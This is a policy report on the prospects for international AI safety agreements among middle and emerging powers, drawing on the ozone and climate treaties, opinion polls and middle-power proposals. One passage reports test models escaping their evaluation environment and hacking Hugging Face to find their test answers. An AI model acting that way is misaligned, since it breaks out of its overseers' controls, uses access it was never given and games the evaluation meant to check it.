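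Ozone negotiators, like climate negotiators, try to reach consensus, but the Montreal Protocol also lets members vote to tighten the schedule for a chemical it already controls. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the change binds every member. Members have not needed to use this power, but a government that refuses to compromise knows it could be outvoted. A limit on AI training would need a similar rule, because members would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve.

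### Brazil and Türkiye as hosts

The host of a negotiation chooses what to emphasise, drafts compromises and decides when to stop. The UAE has an obvious interest in fossil fuels, but as host of the 2023 climate conference in Dubai it produced a stronger text than its critics expected. The text called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems, which no earlier climate conference had done.

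Brazil hosted COP30 in Belém in 2025. President Lula wanted a road map for carrying out the Dubai promise, and more than 80 countries supported the idea. The circumstances were difficult. According to C2ES, an American think tank, the United States sent no delegation for the first time since 1992. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) describes late and inadequate national plans and at least eight proposals to add items to an already crowded agenda.

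Brazil had to leave the fossil fuel road map out of the deal because not every country would agree to it. The conference called for a tripling of money for adaptation by 2035 and agreed to develop a mechanism to help workers and communities through the energy transition. The Brazilian presidency then promised to write road maps on fossil fuels and deforestation itself, outside the formal talks, which let it keep pursuing its main idea with willing countries.

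Türkiye hosted COP31 in Antalya in November 2026 and shared the presidency with Australia, which led the negotiations. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the conference was the longest COP so far and failed to adopt its main political text, the "Antalya pact". The EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours because it lacked clear language on curbing fossil fuels. Many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance, including indecision over a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

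Observers disagree about who caused the failure. *COP31 climate change conference* (European Parliament Research, 2026) blames a small group of parties that blocked language on fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) instead blames the EU for threatening to walk out, and reports that many developing countries were ready to accept the pact despite its faults. Chatterjee and Kung wrote for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests. Both accounts could be accurate, since different parties vetoed the stronger and weaker texts.

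Countries still reached agreement on other issues at the conference. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites the presidency's count of 36 agreed agenda items, although Carbon Brief calls several outcomes limited or procedural. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries endorsed a goal of getting 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035. The presidency had promoted electrification as a theme.

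As hosts, Brazil and Türkiye both offered texts without strong language on fossil fuels, but the EU and its allies accepted Brazil's and refused Türkiye's. The result therefore depended at least as much on how long the more ambitious countries would keep accepting weak texts as on the host's skill. India faced the same choice at its AI summit in New Delhi, where it got nearly everyone to sign by asking for little. If the governments that worry most about severe AI risks stop signing such texts, a future host may end up with no joint statement.

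### Why the ozone treaty worked better

Cheap substitutes were probably the most important advantage of the ozone negotiations. Some of the companies that made CFCs could also make the replacements, so a ban created a market for them. Ending the use of coal, oil and gas meant replacing power stations, vehicles and heating systems, which cost far more. The budgets of the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund have averaged about $170 million a year, while rich countries promised nearly 600 times that amount a year for climate at Copenhagen.

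Cheap substitutes also made compensation and trade threats easier to use. Rich countries could afford to compensate China and India because switching cost so little, and members could threaten to stop trading in CFCs because they expected not to need them. But substitutes do not remove every objection. Solar power is now cheap in most places, yet Saudi Arabia still opposes strong language on fossil fuels because it would lose oil revenue no matter how good the alternatives were.

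Monitoring and bargaining were easier because CFCs had few producers. A few large chemical companies dominated production in the 1980s, and even China had only a dozen CFC factories, so governments could count what left each factory and crossed each border. Carbon dioxide is harder to track because it comes from billions of engines, boilers and fires. The Ozone Secretariat similarly says that HFCs were put under the ozone treaty because they were better suited to controls on production and use than to the climate treaties' controls on emissions.

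The effect of payments is hard to separate from that of the trade bans, because the countries that received payments also faced the bans. China's record suggests that the money mattered both before and after it joined the treaty. According to Zhao and Ortolano, Chinese officials improved their plans after missing the 1996 targets because they wanted to keep receiving grants. The environment agency also gained staff, training and authority by running the programme, so it had its own reason to defend the treaty within the government.

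In the climate talks, countries still argue about who should pay. Pakistan's Ministry of Climate Change says rich countries have tried to get emerging economies such as China and India to contribute too. The Gulf states could face the same demand in AI, since they count as developing countries in the UN climate system but have more to spend than many European governments.

The Montreal Protocol's trade measures worked partly because they were in the treaty from the start and applied to everyone. Neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the Paris Agreement has similar measures. The EU has since introduced a charge on the carbon emitted in making some imports, which many developing countries see as protectionism. A penalty set by importing countries is much harder for India to accept than one it could help write.

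Pfluger doubts that negotiators can repeat the Montreal Protocol's success elsewhere without clear, affordable payments and a credible threat of sanctions. Six years after Pfluger's article, negotiators repeated much of that success at Kigali, but within the same treaty and for the same industry.

### What would play each role for AI

| Feature | Ozone | Climate | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Other chemicals, at modest cost | Costly in the 1990s, often cheap now | Less capable models, or supervised access to a frontier model |
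| Producers | A few chemical companies | Very many | A few chipmakers, but anyone can copy open weights |
| Payments | About $6.2 billion in budgets over 36 years | $100 billion a year promised by 2020 | Computing time, model access, money for testing |
| Trade measures | Bans on trade with non-members | None in the treaties | Limits on chips and cloud services |
| Independent check | Measurements of the air | National reports, satellites and air measurements | Power use and chip records |

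For many civilian uses, a substitute for a dangerous AI model already exists. A Nigerian hospital that wants to transcribe Hausa speech does not need a model that can help design a pathogen. If a hospital or company does need a frontier model, supervised access from abroad could be the substitute. Perhaps its country could also have a right, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, to suspend its obligations if that access is cut off.

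Supervised access would not satisfy a country that wants its own AI industry. India similarly worried about relying on foreign refrigerants, and the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund responded by helping companies in developing countries make or use the replacements themselves. Doing the same for AI is riskier, because transferring the technology behind a frontier model could also transfer its dangerous capabilities.

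Payments could cover much of the cost of testing and information sharing. The fund's $695 million for the next three years would be enough to employ more than 2,000 AI evaluators at $100,000 a year each. Paying countries to give up frontier projects would be much harder. The fund's budgets since 1991 add up to only about a fifth of the cost of the $30 billion Stargate UAE cluster.

Chips are an even narrower chokepoint than CFCs were. But the American export rules are aimed mainly at China, while the ozone trade bans applied to any country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol and did not comply with its controls. An Indonesian data centre cannot earn an exemption from American licensing by meeting an agreed safety standard.

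A long grace period would be dangerous in an AI agreement. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given result would fall by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years. China's extra CFCs during its grace period made the ozone problem somewhat worse but did not undo other countries' reductions, whereas one country that trained or released a sufficiently dangerous model during its grace period could defeat an AI agreement. Delays would be safer for reporting rules or the accreditation of testers than for the limit itself.

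If an AI agreement followed Kigali's baselines and gave each country a quota based on how many chips it owned in some future year, governments would have a reason to buy as many as possible before then. Negotiators could use a past year instead, but India and Nigeria would object that this rewarded the countries that had started early. Setting the same ceiling for every country, with paid access above it, might be easier to defend.

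Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to detect. Scientists found the illegal CFC-11 without entering a factory, because the gas spread through the atmosphere. A training run leaves no such trace, even when the data centre is easy to see.

The most serious difference between AI and CFCs is military. Pakistan gained no military advantage when India gave up CFCs, but if India gave up advanced AI, Pakistan or China might gain one in cyberattacks, intelligence or weapons. A fund for new equipment could not compensate a government that thought it was risking defeat in a war. India would want proof that its rivals had stopped, and perhaps protection if they had not. In this respect AI is more like nuclear weapons, where the most exposed countries needed separate deals or stayed out.

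Climate negotiators partly avoided this difficulty by making exceptions for the armed forces. At Kyoto the United States obtained an exemption for emissions from multilateral military operations, and reporting of military emissions is still incomplete. The climate treaties could work despite this gap because armed forces produce only a small share of the world's emissions. A similar exemption from a limit on AI training would be much more damaging, because a government could move its largest and most dangerous project into the defence ministry.

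## Public opinion and the specialists' dispute over joint action

India joined the Montreal Protocol although hardly any group in the country was asking it to. AI is far more visible than refrigerant chemicals, so voters may have more influence over an AI safety agreement. Polls from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what voters would accept, though pollsters mostly ask about AI in daily life and seldom about treaties.

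### What people in these countries think of AI

The most useful survey comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which polled people in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report the results in *How People Around the World View AI*. In the seven countries in the table, Pew interviewed people in person, so it also reached those who are not online. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both, and how far they trusted several governments to regulate AI effectively.

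| Country | Heard a lot about AI | More concerned | More excited | Trust own country | Trust the US | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 14% | 19% | 16% | 89% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 18% | 32% | 14% | 74% | 54% | 64% |
| South Africa | 30% | 30% | 18% | 64% | 50% | 57% |
| Türkiye | 19% | 26% | 19% | 60% | 23% | 32% |
| Kenya | 12% | 31% | 17% | 54% | 62% | 61% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 24% | 20% | 46% | 79% | 79% |
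| Brazil | 22% | 48% | 10% | 36% | 35% | 32% |
| Median of 25 countries | 34% | 34% | 16% | 55% | 37% | 27% |

Brazilians are almost as worried about AI as Americans, half of whom are more concerned than excited. Worry is below the median in the other six countries, partly because many people there know little about AI. About a quarter of Indians did not answer the question, and fewer than half of Indians and Kenyans had heard even a little about AI. Such opinions can change quickly. Stanford HAI's *Public opinion* reports that nervousness about AI rose by 14 percentage points in India between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country surveyed, while excitement rose by only 2 points.

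The trust figures complicate the argument that rules written by the United States and China alone would lack legitimacy. Nigerians trust both superpowers to regulate AI far more than they trust Nigeria, and most Kenyans trust both too. The Nigerian public may therefore fear exclusion less than the officials who raised it at the United Nations. Brazilians distrust everyone on the list, so Brazil's signature on such rules might not reassure them much. But Poushter and colleagues found that people's answers closely follow their general opinion of each country, and Pew asked the question before the June 2026 cut-off.

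### Samples and question wording

Brazil looks much more optimistic in another poll. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Nigeria had the highest net share of people who expected AI to improve society, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The two results for Brazil are compatible, since someone can expect AI to improve society and still feel more worried than excited about encountering it in daily life. Just over a third of all respondents put AI among their main concerns for the next five years, and loss of human control over advanced systems was one of the most common fears.

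Online surveys tend to reach people who are richer and more familiar with technology. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries in March and April 2026, and found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Ipsos warns that its Indian respondents are more urban and of a higher social class than India's population as a whole. It has usually asked about nervousness and excitement separately, so people can say yes to both, whereas Pew made them choose. In Ipsos's 2024 survey, 80% of Indonesians but only 39% of Americans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

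Few pollsters cover the Gulf, but an online survey that Ipsos (2026) ran for Google in autumn 2025 included about 1,000 people each in the UAE and Nigeria. Some respondents were recruited while browsing other websites, a method called "river sampling", so the results are weak evidence about Nigerians who are rarely online. Google sells AI, which is a reason to check the wording of any question it paid for.

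Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* finds that people in emerging economies trust AI more than people in advanced ones and are more likely to think existing safeguards are adequate, even after allowing for age and education. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, India and Nigeria all fit this pattern strongly. Across the study's 47 countries, about 70% of people thought AI needed regulation. Satisfaction with current safeguards is hard to interpret in the Gulf monarchies, where some respondents may not want to criticise the government, and in Nigeria, whose AI bill has not passed.

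### The question pollsters rarely ask

Pollsters in the United States and Britain regularly ask whether governments should slow or ban development of the most powerful AI. Such questions are rare outside rich countries, so nobody knows whether most Indonesians or Emiratis would support a limit on training. Someone who worries about deepfakes might still want their country to build a frontier model.

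The closest substitute is a question about international cooperation in general. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) reports that 55% of people worldwide support such cooperation even if it means compromising on some national interests. Support was 81% in India (the highest of any country surveyed), 71% in Nigeria and 64% in Brazil, but below the worldwide figure in Saudi Arabia and Indonesia. However, people can support compromise in the abstract without accepting a particular one. Indian governments have refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than half a century without much objection from voters.

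Together, the polls suggest that voters in these countries would leave their governments fairly free to set policy. They show little sign of public opposition to sharing information or testing models, or of public demand to restrict frontier development. Brazil is the most likely exception, because worry is already high there.

### Proposals to build a frontier model together

Because voters apply so little pressure, officials and their advisers will probably decide how these countries approach an agreement. Many of the advisers now favour joint action by states other than the United States and China, an idea that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made prominent in a speech at Davos in January 2026. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives the basic argument that no middle power can match either superpower alone, but a group of them could keep some technological independence.

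The most ambitious plan is to train frontier models together. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that mid-sized economies must otherwise either depend on foreign AI, which its owners can restrict, or fall behind by not using it. They think open-weight models would help only for a while, because security agencies will press for an end to such releases as the models become more dangerous. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so it makes sense for several countries to share the cost, as European governments did with Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN.

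Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equivalent to 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. At 40% of their top speed, 79,000 H100s would perform about 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. That is above California's threshold for a frontier model, but the training run would occupy all of those chips and still use less computation than Grok 4's did. The plan therefore depends on new construction, such as five European sites with more than 100,000 chips each.

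Two of the plan's figures look optimistic. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster of 2028 will cost $20.6 billion. Stargate UAE is already priced at $30 billion, though that probably includes buildings and power as well as chips. They also say that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but this count includes an Indian researcher who has lived in California for twenty years and may not want to leave.

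In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add a safety argument to the case for independence. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, looking for the answers to their own evaluation. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that a country that only buys access to such a model has no say in how the developer trains it. They argue that members of a partnership would have that say and would be under less commercial pressure to hurry, but concede that this would not automatically make a partnership careful.

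A joint laboratory would weaken Washington's power to extract concessions by restricting access to models, and would give its members something to trade in negotiations over a limit. It would also add a competitor. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, when competitors know each other's capabilities, a newcomer adds danger only if it overtakes the runner-up. The laboratory would thus be most dangerous if it succeeded, unless its members were ready to stop when the superpowers did.

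Distributed training makes the plan feasible by letting data centres in different countries work on the same model. Nobody has demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest training runs, but if they work at that scale, inspectors could no longer enforce a limit by watching only the biggest sites.

Developing countries play a small part in these plans. The hardware that Abecassis and colleagues count is mostly European, although one of them, K. VijayRaghavan, is a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government. India could supply engineers and would fit a partnership based on democratic values. The Gulf states could supply money and electricity but would be a poor fit for such a partnership. Nigeria and Indonesia would probably be customers.

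### Testing, bargaining and treaties without the superpowers

Shared testing is cheaper and open to more countries, and *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) makes the theoretical case for it. The paper argues that AI systems are likely to remain opaque, so governments will rely more on certificates, audits and compliance procedures, and whoever runs these will gain influence. When the United States and China cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, technically capable third countries can act as brokers, which would make an agreement less burdensome for both.

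India is a plausible broker, and Kenya already takes part in joint testing. But their neutrality would be fragile as long as evaluators needed American chips and the developers' permission to test closed models. China also might not trust an Indian auditor because of the two countries' border dispute and India's membership of Pax Silica.

Some useful work can proceed without the superpowers' consent. After the New Delhi summit, Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) proposed that middle powers and campaigners focus for two years on prohibited uses and capabilities, transparency rules, and standard incident reports. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) favours smaller and regional meetings over huge ones. Indonesia or Nigeria could take part in such a meeting without having a computing cluster or a large team of evaluators.

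Pooled bargaining power would put more direct pressure on Washington. The research group Forethought proposes a two-stage plan. Middle powers would first keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI advances, mainly by insisting on access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies. They would then use that leverage to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China crush them. This amounts to a ban on one use of AI, and outsiders would have to verify that nobody had secretly trained the model to make exceptions.

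Such a plan suits rich allies best. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea and Japan supply memory and materials. The emerging AI powers mostly have other kinds of leverage, such as India's market or the Gulf's electricity and capital. They would also have trouble making a common demand of developers. Schwab and colleagues found that 58% of the documents they examined set rules for general-purpose AI without defining it, and that only the EU and South Korea combine a definition with a numerical threshold.

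Any member might also accept a better offer from one of the superpowers. Chatham House describes the UAE's alignment with the United States as a strategic choice from a position of strength, in which it gave up full technological independence for privileged access to American AI and investment. If India accepted similar terms from Washington, the coalition would lose its largest market. In Barrett's treaty model, outsiders gain by free-riding, but here a superpower could also reward them for staying out.

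The boldest proposal is a treaty that middle powers would start by themselves, and the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture have published a plan for one. According to Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the plan would require middle powers to threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to stop the United States, an ally of many of them, from building superintelligence. Such a threat would change American incentives, but perhaps in favour of secrecy and retaliation. A milder approach, of which the Call for Control is an example, is to publish demands and hope that the superpowers join later.

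### Leicht's case against trying to steer American developers

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in January 2026 that countries outside the United States and China cannot control how American companies develop AI and should stop trying. Regulation through market access worked for data protection because European officials wrote the rules before many politicians were paying attention. AI is now a matter of national strategy, so a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask the US government to intervene. Leicht thinks the UN can do nothing about AI against the wishes of a major power.

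Leicht also considers these attempts harmful. American supporters of AI safety already have to deny that they want to import European rules, and publicly describing treaties as a way to constrain the United States gives its government a reason to reject them. The plan by ControlAI and Conjecture would reward any member that stopped cooperating, and it calls for governments with little money and few allies to spend that money and strain those alliances for a global cause.

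Leicht proposes instead that governments prepare for AI that others will build. They should strengthen their defences against criminals and terrorists who use it, plan for the possibility that income moves from their workers to American laboratories they cannot tax, and try to prevent wars that might start because one country gained an advantage first. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and might even lead, in putting frontier AI to good use in their governments and economies.

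The June cut-off exposed a weakness in this advice, because a country that had rebuilt its public services around American models could lose access to them overnight. By mid-2026 Leicht was arguing for a joint frontier project (*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*). Reed puts the estimated cost at about $500 billion over four years, shared among allied democracies, which is roughly a hundred times the IndiaAI Mission and Brazil's national plan combined. Leicht dismisses anything smaller as self-deception. In a reply, *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj worries that setting the minimum so high could become an argument for doing nothing.

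Leicht's two positions are compatible because the joint project is meant to protect its members' interests, not to restrain American companies. Leicht had already acknowledged in January that stronger middle powers might one day influence frontier development. But limiting the project to allied democracies excludes the Gulf states, which have the most money to spend, and perhaps India, which has avoided alliances.

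Schwab and colleagues tested the January argument against actual laws and found that the countries in their sample have already done much of what Leicht recommends. Most of their rules apply to people and organisations that use AI. Of the provisions on assessing large-scale risks, 46% give the task to a public authority. These findings partly support Leicht's account of what such states can do, but the approach is limited because many of these duties depend on older rules for other harms. A bank, for example, may have to report a fraud or a data breach, but not a dangerous model failure that caused neither.

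If Brazil demands documents as a condition of market access, a developer need not change how it trains its model, because it can often sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. But some safety measures have to be built into the model itself. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that the EU's code of practice requires such measures, and that developers who have signed it will apply them worldwide because separate versions would cost too much. If so, a rule backed by several large markets could affect training, provided that complying cost a developer less than asking Washington to fight the rule.

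Leicht's argument is persuasive for limits on training, because no combination of India, Brazil and the Gulf states could force the United States to stop. It is weaker for testing and incident reports, which are much less of a burden on developers. The superpowers' agreement in September to hold talks on AI safety also suggests that the American government may accept some international rules. However, India has had to ask for a place in those talks, which fits Leicht's view that such countries have little influence.

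### Waiting for a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that any strategy will produce quick results under present conditions. They blame rapid geopolitical change, weak institutions and the imbalance between governments and private companies, and conclude that fast progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. Most existing efforts stop at transparency, classifying risks or voluntary restraint. Wilkinson and colleagues include middle powers among the obstacles because these countries are basing their plans for economic growth on AI.

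Governments have reached agreements after a disaster before. They adopted two nuclear conventions, one on early notification of accidents and one on emergency assistance, within five months of the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986. Neither convention limited what a country could build.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare now. Chatham House recommends drafting treaties in advance and leaving disputes over enforcement, costs and sovereignty until states approve the treaties and bring them into force. International bodies could also prepare emergency procedures that need no new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

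This approach is risky because the first serious crisis might be irreversible. A smaller crisis also might not lead to cooperation. When the US government became alarmed about Anthropic's models in June 2026, it shut foreigners out instead of calling an international meeting.

Delay would also benefit some countries more than others. The questions that Chatham House would postpone are the ones that India, Brazil and Pakistan care about most. In an emergency, the United States and China would know the most about what had gone wrong, and they could give other governments little time to review their terms. Emerging AI powers would do better to join the drafting early and insist on at least a provisional answer about who pays and who decides.

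### Carnegie's four scenarios

The best strategy also depends on how the technology develops. In their October 2026 article for Carnegie, Winter-Levy and colleagues build four scenarios from two uncertainties, how fast the frontier advances and how far the best models stay ahead of open or cheap ones. The article covers national strategy, not treaties, so the last column of the table is an inference.

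| Scenario | Frontier progress | Gap between best and cheap models | Likely effect on joining a safety agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Guaranteed access is the main attraction |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Access matters, but countries can wait for better terms |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Nearly every country's participation matters |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Little reason to accept more than testing and reporting |

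In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group pulls far ahead because it has the most computing power and can stop others from copying its methods. A common way to copy is distillation, training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips and restricts the strongest systems, as it briefly did in June. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise some middle powers to secure a position in the supply chain, or another form of mutual dependence, that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

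In that world, two states could almost reach a safety agreement by themselves. India and Brazil would have little power to spoil it, and the United States could offer them access in return for joining. But they would be accepting whatever terms the United States set, and it would need their support less.

A small gap between the leading models and free ones gives emerging AI powers more influence and makes agreement harder. If progress is also fast, a company in Jakarta or Riyadh could soon download and modify a model as dangerous as the leaders' current best. The superpowers would then have a strong reason to bring Indonesia and Saudi Arabia into an agreement, but offers of access to the leading models would be worth less because free models would be nearly as good. Limits on publishing model weights would be the most important part of the agreement and the part that countries without their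 own models would most dislike.

The best open-weight model of late 2026 is only about three months behind, so the gap between public models is closer to small than large, though unreleased models could make the true gap larger. Winter-Levy and colleagues also warn that the size of the gap and the speed of progress are connected, because progress that depends on ever larger clusters would be fast and would favour whoever owned the clusters.

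They recommend choices that would help in several scenarios, especially gaining control of something the AI industry needs. They cite Taiwan's investment in chips in the early 1980s as a successful bet. By the same reasoning, a government could commit now to testing models and reporting incidents, which would be useful in all four scenarios, and ask for a review clause before accepting a limit on training.

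### Forecasts and simulations

Researchers have done little to test these arguments. No published policy simulation or structured expert forecast appears to have treated India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria or a Gulf state as a separate party in negotiating an AI safety agreement. Players in the best-known exercises usually represent the American and Chinese governments and the leading companies. Forecasters have made many predictions about when AI will reach particular abilities but few about which countries would sign a treaty.

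A simulation could test some of the disagreements fairly cheaply. Organisers could give former Indian, Brazilian and Emirati diplomats a draft agreement to limit AI training, then repeat the negotiation with different numbers of chips in each country. They could also vary the side payments, such as guaranteed model access in one round and a seat on the governing council in another. The results would show which terms experienced negotiators reject first, though they would not predict what the diplomats' governments would do.
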